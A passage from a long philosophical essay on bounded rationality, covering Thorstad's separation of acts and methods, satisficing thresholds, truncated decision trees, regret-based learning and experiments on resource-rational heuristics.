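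Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, considers the view that you can do something if you would succeed by trying. Suppose that ten miners are in shaft A and that, if you tried to save them all, you would block A just because you like the letter. On this view you can save all ten, even though your success would be pure luck. In another post, Schwarz argues that the options in a decision problem should not include everything an agent is able to do. Suppose Bob suspects, correctly, that a button works the light. His option is to press the button, not to turn on the light by pressing it, because decision theory also has to consider what happens if the button does something else. For the same reason, an agent that cannot tell which strategy is best has "Run program A" as an option, but not "Run the strategy that will do best".

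### When the agent has no usable probabilities

The agent with three programs knew how likely each kind of problem was. Often an agent has no such probabilities, for example because it has never used its methods on this sort of problem. Sometimes this doesn't matter. If your confidence that the miners are in shaft A is only "between 0.3 and 0.7", blocking either shaft saves between 3 and 7 miners on average, so blocking neither, which saves 9, is still better. If your confidence is "between 0.05 and 0.95", blocking A saves between 0.5 and 9.5 on average, so there is no definite answer to whether it is better than blocking neither.

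One could instead choose the act whose worst outcome is best. This rule also favours blocking neither shaft, which saves nine miners wherever they are. But if blocking neither would save only one, the rule would still recommend it, even though tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block would give all ten an even chance of survival. You can work out that chance from the coin alone, without a probability for where the miners are.

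An agent can also choose between programs A and B by tossing a coin, and will solve five problems on average whichever kind they are. But if only one of a thousand specialised programs works, choosing at random solves an average of 0.01 problems. And an agent can't randomly choose a method it hasn't thought of.

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) discusses an extreme case. Even a mundane decision may have large effects on the distant future, and people are often clueless about what those effects will be. Someone who tried to work out these effects first might never decide anything. The paper distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns what people choose, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they decide. It argues that people can decide rationally by using heuristics that simplify or ignore the long-run effects.

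An agent needs some reason to think that one heuristic is better than another. Jesse Clifton and a coauthor consider the suggestion that bounded agents should use heuristics that lead to "good performance". They can't find a meaning for this phrase that both respects the agent's ultimate goals and gives it much guidance. It might mean, for example, that the heuristic's results converge quickly enough to a good level. Logical induction has a guarantee of this kind, but only for the long run. An agent that has no idea how well its methods perform can't follow the advice to use one that performs well.

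### Thorstad on acts and methods

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad tries to explain how a sensible method can lead to a bad choice. In his example, someone who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She finds an excellent room for $100 with a good rewards programme, but it is six miles away, so she keeps looking and books a barely satisfactory room for nearly $150.

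Satisficing was a reasonable way to choose, but it treats a room at $149 and a room at $1 as equally cheap, ignores anything she didn't put on her list, and never lets a low price make up for an extra mile. She ends up with the worse room and would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. Thorstad calls this paradox the problem of rational irrationality. Knight accepted that it can be rational to be irrational, which Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid saying. The other paradox is the regress of deciding how to decide.

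On the **way of indirection**, an act is rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating. If it was rational for the traveller to satisfice, it was also rational for her to book the room. According to Thorstad, this is the orthodox view among theorists of bounded rationality, and Simon held it. Some of these theorists also apply it to the regress, by looking for the best option in a complete problem like Lipman's and counting whatever that option leads to as rational.

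Thorstad objects that this approach hides mistakes. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many intelligent people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Studies suggest that they are aware they might be wrong. They may still have been right not to check, since checking every quick answer takes a lot of effort. Suppose quick answers are right 95% of the time, a mistake loses 10 points and checking loses 1. Not checking loses only 0.5 points on average, so it is the better policy. Even so, "ten cents" is a bad answer reached by poor reasoning, and we can't say that if the answer inherits its status from the policy.

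Another approach, the **way of weakening**, rejects the claim that the agent ought to follow the best strategy and counts an act as rational if it is good enough. This suits someone choosing among expensive vinegars, who shouldn't need half an hour to pick one. But Michael Slote, who defends a view of this kind, also applies it to a woman selling her house, who asks for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad can't see why it would be rational to turn down the extra money, which she could at least give to charity. He also points out that people who learn of their mistakes in experiments usually want to correct them rather than defend them as good enough.

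His most difficult example is a mother who is so busy paying for food and keeping the lights on that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. It was rational for her to focus on the urgent problems. Thorstad thinks her family can still blame her for taking the loan, and concludes that taking it was irrational. This argument seems weaker than his others. Schwarz says we wouldn't blame Maisy for leaving the safe shut, and the mother may have been almost as unable to see what to do. The house sale is a more convincing example because the seller knows about the extra money and can easily take it.

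**Level separation.** Thorstad's own view is that we should judge acts and methods separately, and judge each by whether it is the best available:

$$\text{Act } a \text{ is rational if and only if } EU(a) \ge EU(b) \text{ for every other act } b$$

$$\text{Method } m \text{ is rational if and only if } EU(m) \ge EU(n) \text{ for every other method } n$$

The time and effort spent deliberating lower the expected utility of a method but not that of an act. Suppose that satisficing gets the traveller a room worth 60, minus 5 for time and effort, while comparing every room in town would get her one worth 80, minus 30. Satisficing is the rational method, because it yields 55 rather than 50. But if booking the $100 room was worth 75, booking the room worth 60 was an irrational act. Thorstad thinks this removes the paradox, because the method is rational and the booking is irrational, so nothing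 is both rational and irrational.

He adds that theorists should pay at least as much attention to methods as to acts. He illustrates this with someone who believes that society owes housing only to people who are not homeless through their own irrational choices. This person would deny the mother help if they looked only at the loan, but would find it unfair not to house her if they looked at how she divided her attention.

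### What level separation does for the regress

According to Thorstad, a solution to the regress should identify which decision problem a bounded agent faces, show that the problem usually has a rational solution, and explain how such an agent could face it at all. He answers that agents face several problems, such as what to do, how to deliberate about it, and how to choose a way of deliberating. Each has its own answer, so a single solution doesn't have to cover them all.

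He thinks people probably face only the first few of these problems, because they can't respond to reasons at higher levels. At the twelfth level, it would be rational not to deliberate. People also don't need to represent the higher problems in detail. They may notice that an answer feels uncertain and think again, without forming any theory about their own thinking.

Thorstad's view answers the complaint that the agent has no complete problem to solve, but it helps less with the baker who wonders whether to look at last week's receipts. It implies that there are right answers about whether to look and how long to calculate, and the baker still has to find them. It also doesn't guarantee a best method when every method is slightly worse than some other method. Thorstad acknowledges that the usual sources of rational dilemmas remain.

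Judging everything directly can also produce verdicts that an agent can't all satisfy. In Syndicate's symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Jeremy Shipley gives the example of a magistrate who follows John Stuart Mill. The best general principle protects free speech, but the best act in a particular case may be to suppress some hateful speech, and the magistrate can't do both. Similarly, the traveller can't book the best room and stick to the best method if that method leads her to another room. Level separation correctly describes what is good and bad about each course, but she still has to pick one.

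### Assessing agents and guiding them

Thorstad's view mostly assesses agents rather than guiding them. If we judge acts by their ordinary expected utilities, the only rational reply to the £100 offer for the factors of 82,717 is "181 and 457", even if someone reasoned sensibly to a different answer. His standard for methods is more useful, since a person can sometimes tell that comparing every hotel isn't worth the trouble. But applying it exactly requires the figures 55 and 50, and a traveller without them may not know which method is rational.

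Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, accepts that "ought" implies "can". He suggests that the limits that excuse an agent are those of its cognitive architecture, the parts of its mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of this architecture, but having forgotten a partner's birthday is not. Thorstad is replying to Jennifer Carr, who argued that there is no principled way to decide which limits should count. His proposal gives reasonable results for most of her examples. Slow processing lowers the standard an agent must meet, but using an unreliable heuristic does not, because the same mind could have used a better one.

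However, not knowing a combination or which method is best isn't a feature of anyone's architecture. The "can" in Thorstad's principle therefore seems closer to Schwarz's effective ability than to his transparent ability. If so, Thorstad escapes the dilemma by denying that agents ought to do only what they can knowingly do. He also doesn't require agents to be lucky, because he judges methods by the agent's evidence and not by how they turn out.

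In Syndicate's symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that this standard is too demanding. Thorstad wants to show that many apparent mistakes in reasoning are rational for people with limited minds. But if people must reason in whatever way does the most good, they should be working out how to help others instead of reading celebrity gossip, and most of them would be highly irrational. Quanbeck would add less demanding kinds of rationality, such as reasoning well about whatever question one has chosen. Thorstad replies that it may be just as hard to tell what these would require. He admits that people will often fail to find the best of many options, but says they can often find a good one. He suggests that we could call acts more or less rational instead of either rational or irrational.

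Moral philosophers have long separated a standard of correctness from a decision procedure for this reason. Agrawal and Danks describe R. M. Hare's version in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*. An archangel with unlimited ability to think works out the best act every time, while a "prole" who can't think critically relies on simple principles. Hare thought people are somewhere in between and should do some of each, but he lacked the psychological evidence to say how much.

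Agrawal and Danks recommend maxims, which are rules that an agent usually follows but may override. Maxims are meant to avoid two familiar problems with moral rules. Someone may keep to a rule while knowing that breaking it would be better, or may add so many exceptions that the rule just means "Do what is best". Chess players avoid both problems by treating control of the centre as a maxim. They try to control it because they can't calculate to the end of the game, but they give it up if they see a forced checkmate in three moves.

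This distinction removes the contradiction between the three claims. The best strategy is the correct one to follow even if the agent can't identify it, much as Weatherson thinks, and the agent can use some other procedure in the meantime. But the distinction doesn't supply that procedure. Maxims such as "Control the centre" help because generations of players have tested them, and an agent facing an unfamiliar problem may have no such tested maxims.

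Holly Smith takes the need for guidance more seriously. In *Making Morality Work* (2018), she examines the demand that moral principles be usable. Roughly, a person can use a principle if, whenever they want its guidance, they can derive from it an instruction to do something they believe they can do. Someone who wrongly believes that the miners are in shaft A can use the principle "Save everyone", with terrible results, but someone who has no idea where they are cannot use it. Smith favours a two-level theory, which keeps an ideal principle that states what makes acts right but must also supply principles that people can use when they are unable to apply the ideal one. The agent may still be unsure which of the usable principles to choose, and then has the same problem as before.

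### Weirich's rules for nonideal agents

In *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004; reviewed by Adam Morton, 2005), Paul Weirich tries to supply rules that agents can follow. He distinguishes the choice a person makes from the process that led to it. For example, someone might have plenty of evidence that the market is about to crash but sell their shares because of an alarming horoscope. Selling is the right choice, but they reached it in the wrong way.

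Under Weirich's rule, agents who can easily correct their mistakes should correct the relevant ones and then maximise expected utility. If correcting mistakes is difficult or takes a lot of resources, the agent need only make a reasonable effort before maximising. Some mistakes cannot be corrected. For example, a person might start travelling by train out of an irrational fear of flying and then discover that trains are comfortable. They now have a good reason to prefer trains, even though the preference began as a mistake.

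These rules define "best" by the agent's own beliefs and values, after reasonable corrections. They seem more usable than an instruction to follow whatever strategy is in fact best, because a person can ask whether they have checked the obvious sources of error. Weirich can also recommend a decision in the circumstances and still call it irrational, because it depends on mistakes the agent should not have made.

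Morton doubts that the rules work for people, because trying to maximise may give worse results than a shortcut, even after reasonable corrections. Weirich's answer is to include the cost of deciding, but then a person might correctly calculate early in life that they should never calculate again. Morton also thinks that many agents can't tell which of their mistakes they could correct or how much effort it would take. He suspects that Weirich would call such an agent incurably irrational, but says it "looks a lot like you and me".

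The first step of the best plan may also be a bad choice if the agent won't take the later steps. Suppose that doing A and then B is worth 10, A without B is worth 0, and C is worth 6. An agent who could do B but predictably won't should probably choose C. Morton isn't sure what Weirich would say about this case. He concludes that if rules for nonideal agents exist, they are probably like Weirich's, but that there may be none. He doesn't think a lack of rules would be a disaster. Few philosophers believe that there are rules for what to believe, yet people still have useful principles for weighing evidence.

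### Whether to keep the ideal

Some philosophers would keep the ideal standard even though nobody can meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an ideal can help us compare real agents, since an adult who checks many beliefs for consistency seems more rational than a child who checks few. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee go further and deny that standards for belief depend on what a person can do. In one example, a mother has evidence that shows her son is guilty of a crime, but she is psychologically unable to believe it. Her evidence still seems to support his guilt. Feldman and Conee also mention grades that most students can't achieve, as another example of a standard that people can't always meet.

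Belinda's case is persuasive about evidence, which supports a conclusion whether or not anyone can accept it, but less so about methods, because the best one depends partly on the agent's limits. Ralph Wedgwood pictures the ideal as an angel inside the thinker's head who knows all the thinker's mental states and does any necessary calculations. Thorstad notes that one can accept both this ideal and bounded rationality as different kinds of assessment, but he is inclined to think that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes people's limits into account.

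There may also be no ideal to approach, an objection the philosopher John Pollock made about plans. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time, has about 10⁹⁰ possible plans. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, he argues that a realistic agent can't aim to find the best plan, and that comparing plans simply by their expected values doesn't work. He recommends starting with a plan that is good enough and looking for small improvements. An agent can do this even when it has no idea what the best plan would be, although small improvements may miss a very different plan that is much better.

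LessWrong's topic page on *Bounded Rationality* describes it as a type of rationality, not irrationality. The researcher Abram Demski wants a theory that fits this description. In *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* (2020), he argues that we should look for principles that bounded agents can fully satisfy, rather than settle for ideals that only set an upper limit on how well an agent can do.

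Demski's main reason is that nobody has explained how to approximate an ideal. An agent can't measure how far it is from the ideal choice without knowing what that choice is. Copying one part of an ideal policy may even make things worse, as when the walker in the maze takes one turn of the shortest route and ends up circling an island. An agent also can't work out how to repair an inconsistency from an ideal of consistency alone. Suppose someone puts the expected value of an event at 4.2, then divides the event into two separate possibilities and estimates that these contribute 1.1 and 3.4, which makes 4.5. They would usually trust the more detailed estimate and change the 4.2 to 4.5. Demski thinks a theory of rationality should explain when that is the right repair.

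He hopes that rationality can become more like optimality in computer science, where people usually call a sorting speed optimal only if some real program can achieve it. He takes encouragement from logical induction, which began as an attempt to approximate an ideal set of beliefs and ended with a standard for the approximations themselves.

A reader of Demski's post suggested a different test, which closely resembles bounded optimality. In this test, an ideal agent that shares your values chooses which program you will run from all those you could run. You become more rational whenever you switch to a program that this agent would rank higher. Demski agreed that this was roughly right, but said it was of little use to him without advice on how to approximate it, since he couldn't simply turn himself into the best program.

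## Rules that can be carried out, and how they can be justified

An agent that can't turn itself into the best program can still follow a simpler rule, but it needs a reason to trust that rule over others. It might derive the rule from a model of its problem, prove that the rule never does too badly, rely on the rule's past results, or argue that the rule suits the environment.

### Deriving a rule from a model

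*Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) illustrates satisficing with someone buying a car. The buyer decides which features the car must have, such as an automatic gearbox and a price below $10,000, then looks at the cars on the lot one at a time and takes the first that has them all. The rule doesn't specify how demanding the buyer should be.

A model can settle that. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and looking at another offer costs 0.02. If the buyer already has an offer worth *r*, one more look improves on it by an average of

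$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

This equals the cost of looking when *r* is 0.8, so the best rule is to accept anything above 0.8 and reject anything below it.

| Lowest acceptable offer | Offers seen, on average | Average value of the accepted offer | Value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
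| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

In this problem, satisficing maximises expected utility, and the buyer only has to compare each offer with a fixed threshold. But to set the right threshold, the buyer has to know how good the offers tend to be. If the best offers are worth 0.85 instead of 1, a buyer who holds out for 0.8 looks at 17 offers on average and ends up with about 0.49 after costs. The right threshold would have been 0.67, which would have left the buyer with an average of 0.67 after costs. If every offer is worth less than 0.8, a buyer who holds out for 0.8 never stops looking.

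As a correction, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) suggests in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that a buyer who reaches a standard quickly and easily should probably raise it. It seems just as sensible to lower the standard after a long run of rejections, though how fast to lower it depends on what offers are available.

Hammond finds satisficing hard to motivate except as a compromise between a better decision and the cost of searching for one. He would therefore apply it to the choice of a model, so that the agent settles for one that is detailed enough and then takes the best act according to it.

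### Cutting off a decision tree

The models Hammond has in mind are decision trees, diagrams that branch at every choice and every uncertain event. If the tree is small, the agent can work backwards from the ends. If it is too large, Hammond has the agent cut off some branches and put a number at each cut. The number is the agent's estimate of what the backward calculation would have given for the missing branch. The value *v* of a point *n* in the tree is then

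$$v(n) = \begin{cases} \max_{n'} v(n') & \text{if the agent chooses at } n \\ \sum_{n'} p(n' \mid n)\,v(n') & \text{if an uncertain event occurs at } n \\ \text{the agent's estimate} & \text{if the tree is cut at } n \end{cases}$$

where *n*′ stands for the points that come immediately after *n*. At an uncut end of the tree, the value is the utility of the outcome, as usual. Once the agent has acted, it drops the branches it can no longer reach. This frees some time and memory, which it can use to add detail to the rest of the tree before it decides again.

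Chess players have to work this way because they can rarely calculate to the end of the game. Some chess programs estimate the value of a position by playing many games from it, with a little randomness in the moves, and averaging the results. Hammond also gives an example of a player failing to revise the tree. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. He had planned his losing queen move five moves earlier and had rechecked the plan after every move. Hammond thinks he had become fixated on his earlier model of the game, which is plausible, though Kramnik said he couldn't explain the mistake.

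Hammond's main example is Odysseus and the Sirens. Sailors who know nothing about the Sirens see two options, a short route past an island and a detour that gets them home late. The sorceress Kirke tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens' song stay on the island and die. She then tells him that the crew can pass safely with wax in their ears, and finally that he can hear the song and survive if the crew tie him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds acts or outcomes that were missing from the decision tree, which Hammond calls "enlivening" it.

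A sailor without Kirke can still allow for a danger without knowing what it might be. Suppose arriving early is worth 8, arriving late is worth 5 and dying is worth −100. The sailor adds a branch to the short route for "something else happens", cuts it off immediately and assigns −100 to the cut. If *p* is the probability of that branch, the short route is worth 8(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is less than the 5 for arriving late if *p* is above about 2.8%.

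However, the detour may also hold unknown dangers. If they are as likely and as bad as those on the short route, the short route is better again. Hammond quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, the policy of avoiding actions that might cause harm while the science is unsettled. Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance once one considers the risks on all sides.

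The method therefore depends heavily on the estimates at the cuts. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require justifying these estimates, as well as the agent's probabilities and utilities. He also accepts that nothing can be said about a change the agent has not modelled at all. Odysseus passes the island only once, so he can't test his estimates through repetition, as a chess program can over millions of games.

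### Guarantees for the worst case

Some rules come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on any probabilities. Suppose a beginner can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and has no idea how many days they will go on skiing. In hindsight, the best choice is to rent throughout if they ski for fewer than ten days and to buy on the first day if they ski for more than ten. (At exactly ten days, both cost 10.)

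A good rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the beginner gives up within nine days, this costs no more than the best choice. If not, it costs 9 + 10 = 19, when buying on the first day would have cost 10. The rule therefore never costs more than 1.9 times the best choice in hindsight. No other fixed day gives such a good guarantee. Someone who buys on the ninth day and then gives up has spent 18 instead of 9, and someone who waits until the eleventh day spends 20 instead of 10. (Choosing the day at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers the guarantee to about 1.54 times the best choice on average.)

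David, the shopper, could use the same rule to decide when to spend four hours finding a way to shop that saves five minutes a week. He can shop as usual for 47 weeks and, if the shop hasn't changed its layout by then, spend the four hours. He loses at most 475 minutes, less than twice what he would have lost with perfect foresight. But he has to know that the saving is five minutes a week, just as the skier has to know the prices.

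A guarantee can also be true but useless. Universal search's guarantee, for example, holds only up to a factor that can be 2¹⁰⁰. Even a good guarantee may be a poor guide for an agent that knows something about its situation. If the beginner will ski for either 3 days or 30, with equal probability, renting for three days and then buying costs 8 on average. The rule of renting for nine days and then buying protects against cases the beginner already knows won't happen, and it costs 11 on average, more than buying on the first day.

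### Learning from a track record

An agent that faces many similar problems can go by results. Suppose it has a fixed set of rules *H*, and let *r*ₜ(*h*) be the reward that rule *h* would have earned in round *t*. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is the difference between what the best single rule would have earned and what the agent did earn:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

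If the best of ten rules would have solved 700 problems out of 1,000 and the agent solved 670, its regret is 30.

There is a simple way to keep regret low. The agent gives every rule the same weight at first, and after each round reduces the weights of the rules that did badly. It then picks a rule at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can see how every rule would have done, and it reduces the weights at the right rate, its expected regret with *N* rules is at most

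$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln N}$$

With ten rules, this is about 34 for 1,000 problems and about 340 for 100,000, so the regret per problem shrinks towards zero. The agent needs no assumption about where the problems come from. But regret only compares the agent with the rules on its list, so if all ten are bad, the agent can have low regret and still do badly.

Regret also depends on what the agent would have earned by acting differently, which can be a strange standard when the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which an artificial agent chooses between a certain ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on the same problem, takes the ½, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the ½ earns 500 in 1,000 rounds, but its regret is also 500, because the other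 option would have paid 1 every time. If it switches to that option, it earns nothing. Without randomness, no agent can get its regret below a quarter per round.

An agent that randomizes can keep its regret low, but this isn't always desirable. Suppose the prediction comes from a separate run of the program with fresh random numbers. An agent that takes the second option half the time has no regret on average and earns ½ per round. If it took that option only a quarter of the time, it would have more regret but earn 0.5625 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality mainly because, in cases like this, it can mean earning less.

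Their own criterion uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate *e*ₜ of its reward. Its rivals, which they call hypotheses, are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward *h*ₜ. They usually allow every hypothesis that a computer can work out within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

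$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

(Strictly, the average need not settle down, as long as any excess above zero disappears.) The other condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must keep testing each of them by doing what it recommends. If *M* is the set of rounds in which it does so, the hypothesis's record

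$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The agent may therefore go on ignoring a better offer only if the hypothesis behind it keeps failing to deliver.

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that in every round the agent can either bet on a new remote binary digit of π or take a guaranteed payment. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The guaranteed payment is 0.6 in half the rounds and 0.3 in the others.

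The hypothesis "take the certain payment" always earns what it promises, so its record never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the certain payment. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns slightly more than it promises, provided the agent can't predict the digits. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 too, and the same argument works for 0.499 and so on. Its estimates thus approach an average of at least 0.55, and since it may not overestimate, it must earn that much. It can do so only by taking the 0.6 when it is available and nearly always betting otherwise.

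The agent never has to compute a digit, and it doesn't start with a probability for one. But it needs a long series of such bets, and the criterion doesn't determine what it should do with the first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on a given problem. Their theory is about how an agent learns to decide well over a series of problems. They regard this as the main difference from Russell and Subramanian's approach, which moves the problem from the agent to its designer. As a result, there is a general method for building agents that meet their criterion, though these agents behave reasonably only in the limit. Boundedly optimal programs, by contrast, are hard to find.

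The method resembles an auction. The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis and follows the one that promises the highest reward its account can cover. It then subtracts the promised reward from that account and adds the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 loses 0.4 each time the reward is 0.5. Every account also receives a small allowance, so that the agent keeps testing hypotheses that have failed before. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

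The allowance determines how long "in the limit" is. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If the winning promise is usually 0.5, hypothesis number 100 has to wait about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds before its account can cover a promise that large, however good its advice is. An allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²) also satisfies the conditions of their proof and shortens the wait to about six million rounds. The criterion gives no reason to prefer either allowance.

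They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent needs at least slightly more time than its hypotheses to meet the criterion, so the criterion only compares it with weaker rivals. The criterion also allows very different behaviour. Two agents that meet it may learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. More generally, they can settle close to any pattern of play in which each earns more than it could guarantee for itself.

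### Rules that suit their environment

Gigerenzer and other psychologists justify heuristics by how well they fit the environment in which people use them. They claim that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate, even when using it would take no effort, and they call this a less-is-more effect.

The usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average, and variance is how much the estimates change from one sample of data to another. Leaving aside chance variation that no method could predict,

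$$\text{Expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a traveller wants to estimate the average delay on a bus route, which is really 13 minutes. Single delays have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so their variance is 100. The average of four past journeys has no bias and a variance of 25, so its expected squared error is 25. The rule "assume ten minutes" has no variance and a bias of 3 minutes, so its squared error is 9. The rule has the lower expected squared error until the traveller has records of twelve journeys.

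In a well-known test published in 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared methods for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Take The Best is a heuristic that checks clues in order of reliability and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two. Multiple regression gives every clue a weight calculated from the data. Over 20 sets of real data, regression used 7.7 clues on average and Take The Best used 2.4. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and Take The Best 75%. On new data, Take The Best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

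This is good evidence against the view that heuristics always trade accuracy for speed. But Good's theorem still holds, so free evidence can't lower the expected utility of an agent that responds to it correctly. A traveller with four records could give their average a weight of about a quarter and the ten-minute guess three quarters, for an expected squared error of about 6.6. That is lower than either method achieves alone, but choosing the weight requires some idea of how far off the guess is likely to be.

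The advantage also depends on how much data there is. With enough records, the average beats the guess, and regression can beat a simpler method. So the agent has to know that the heuristic works in its environment, either from having tried it there or from understanding the environment well enough to model it, as Fox did with wall-following.

### How people choose their strategies

People seem to learn from experience which strategy to use. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, presents a theory, developed with the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, in which a person learns to predict how well each strategy will do on a given kind of problem and how long it will take, then chooses the one with the best predicted trade-off between the two. In some of the experiments, the strategies were methods of sorting a list, and the best method depended on the list. For example, swapping neighbouring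 items is quick if the list is short or almost in order, but slow if it is long and jumbled. Lieder found that people's choices of strategy improved with practice, as the theory predicts. Learning in this way would let people avoid most of the regress, because they wouldn't have to work out how to decide each time.

Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025), in *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, doubt that learning is enough for choosing a strategy when there are very many and evaluating even one takes effort. They had people play a video game in which they crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about the order of colours. Players quickly found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, and changed them when the game began to favour others. The model that best fitted their behaviour combines what people have learned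 with a limited amount of thinking about strategies on the spot. If that model is right, people sometimes deliberate about how to decide, but only briefly.

Other researchers have used computers to find which heuristics people should use. In Lieder's experiment, 100 people chose among seven gambles whose payoffs depended on which of four outcomes occurred. They could see the probabilities of the outcomes, but had to pay one cent to uncover each payoff. A computer program searched for the best way to play. It estimated the value of uncovering each payoff by taking a weighted average of what the information would be worth if no more were uncovered afterwards and what perfect information would be worth. It learned the weights from simulated choices. This method was meant to correct the one-step rule's tendency to stop too early. On simpler problems with known solutions, it scored 0.654, compared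 with 0.660 for the best policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule.

The program rediscovered Take The Best, which in this game means uncovering only the payoffs for the most probable outcome. It also found a heuristic that nobody had described, which combines Take The Best with satisficing. The player uncovers payoffs for the most probable outcome one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. People used this heuristic in about 41% of their choices, more than any other.

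After fees, people earned 88.8% as much as the program's strategies, ranging from 84.6% to 92.9% across the four versions of the game. Lieder concludes that they were "at most 88%" as resource-rational as they could be, since the program may have missed better strategies. (Elsewhere he gives the figure as about 85%.) The percentage is high partly because every gamble paid something. Someone who picked at random without uncovering anything would have scored about 81% on the same measure. When the stakes were low and the outcomes were about equally likely, the best strategy found was to pick at random, which earned 13 cents, while people uncovered 2.7 payoffs on average and earned 11 cents.

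A much larger experiment, reported in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022), gave a less favourable figure. It tested 2,368 people in 50 versions of a similar game, which differed in the stakes, the fee for uncovering a payoff and how unequal the probabilities were. People broadly changed their strategies in the same directions as the computer model, for example by stopping sooner when the fee was higher. However, they uncovered 3.8 fewer payoffs than the model on average and earned only 57.1% as many points. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the games and payoffs were different.

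### Whether resource rationality can excuse any error

Critics charge that theorists who choose the costs freely can excuse any mistake. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in 2012 about Bayesian models of the mind, which they called "just-so stories". The charge has some force here, because uncovering a payoff requires effort as well as the fee. If people mind the effort, they may be right to uncover fewer payoffs than the model does.

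Krueger and colleagues tested how much this excuse could explain. They added a hidden cost to their model for each payoff uncovered, and set it so that the model uncovered as many payoffs as people did. The hidden cost accounted for only 23% of the difference in points. Another 63% came from choosing the wrong strategy for the problem, and more than half of that came from people who gambled without looking at anything when they should have looked. The rest came from using the right strategy badly or failing to choose the best gamble given what they had seen. So even with the cost set to match how much people looked, they made many mistakes by the theory's standard.

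They add that a fixed cost for each payoff is only a rough approximation, and that the 23% may not be excusable either, because people may look at too little information. The published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), leaves the claim that people collect too little information out of its abstract, but still concludes that people don't always make full use of the environment's structure when they choose strategies.

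Lieder's low-stakes game is harder to excuse in this way, because people uncovered payoffs when they should have uncovered none, and a hidden cost of looking would make uncovering them even less worthwhile. A defender could reply that it takes effort to realise that looking isn't worthwhile. That may be right, and Lieder acknowledges that his method ignores the cost of choosing what to compute. But if the defender adds this cost only after seeing the results, the critics are right. The theory is easier to defend when researchers fix the costs in advance, or estimate them in one game and use them to predict what people do in another. The combination of Take The Best and satisficing passed a test of this kind, because the program found it without having any such strategy built in, and people then used it mostly where the program's results favoured it.
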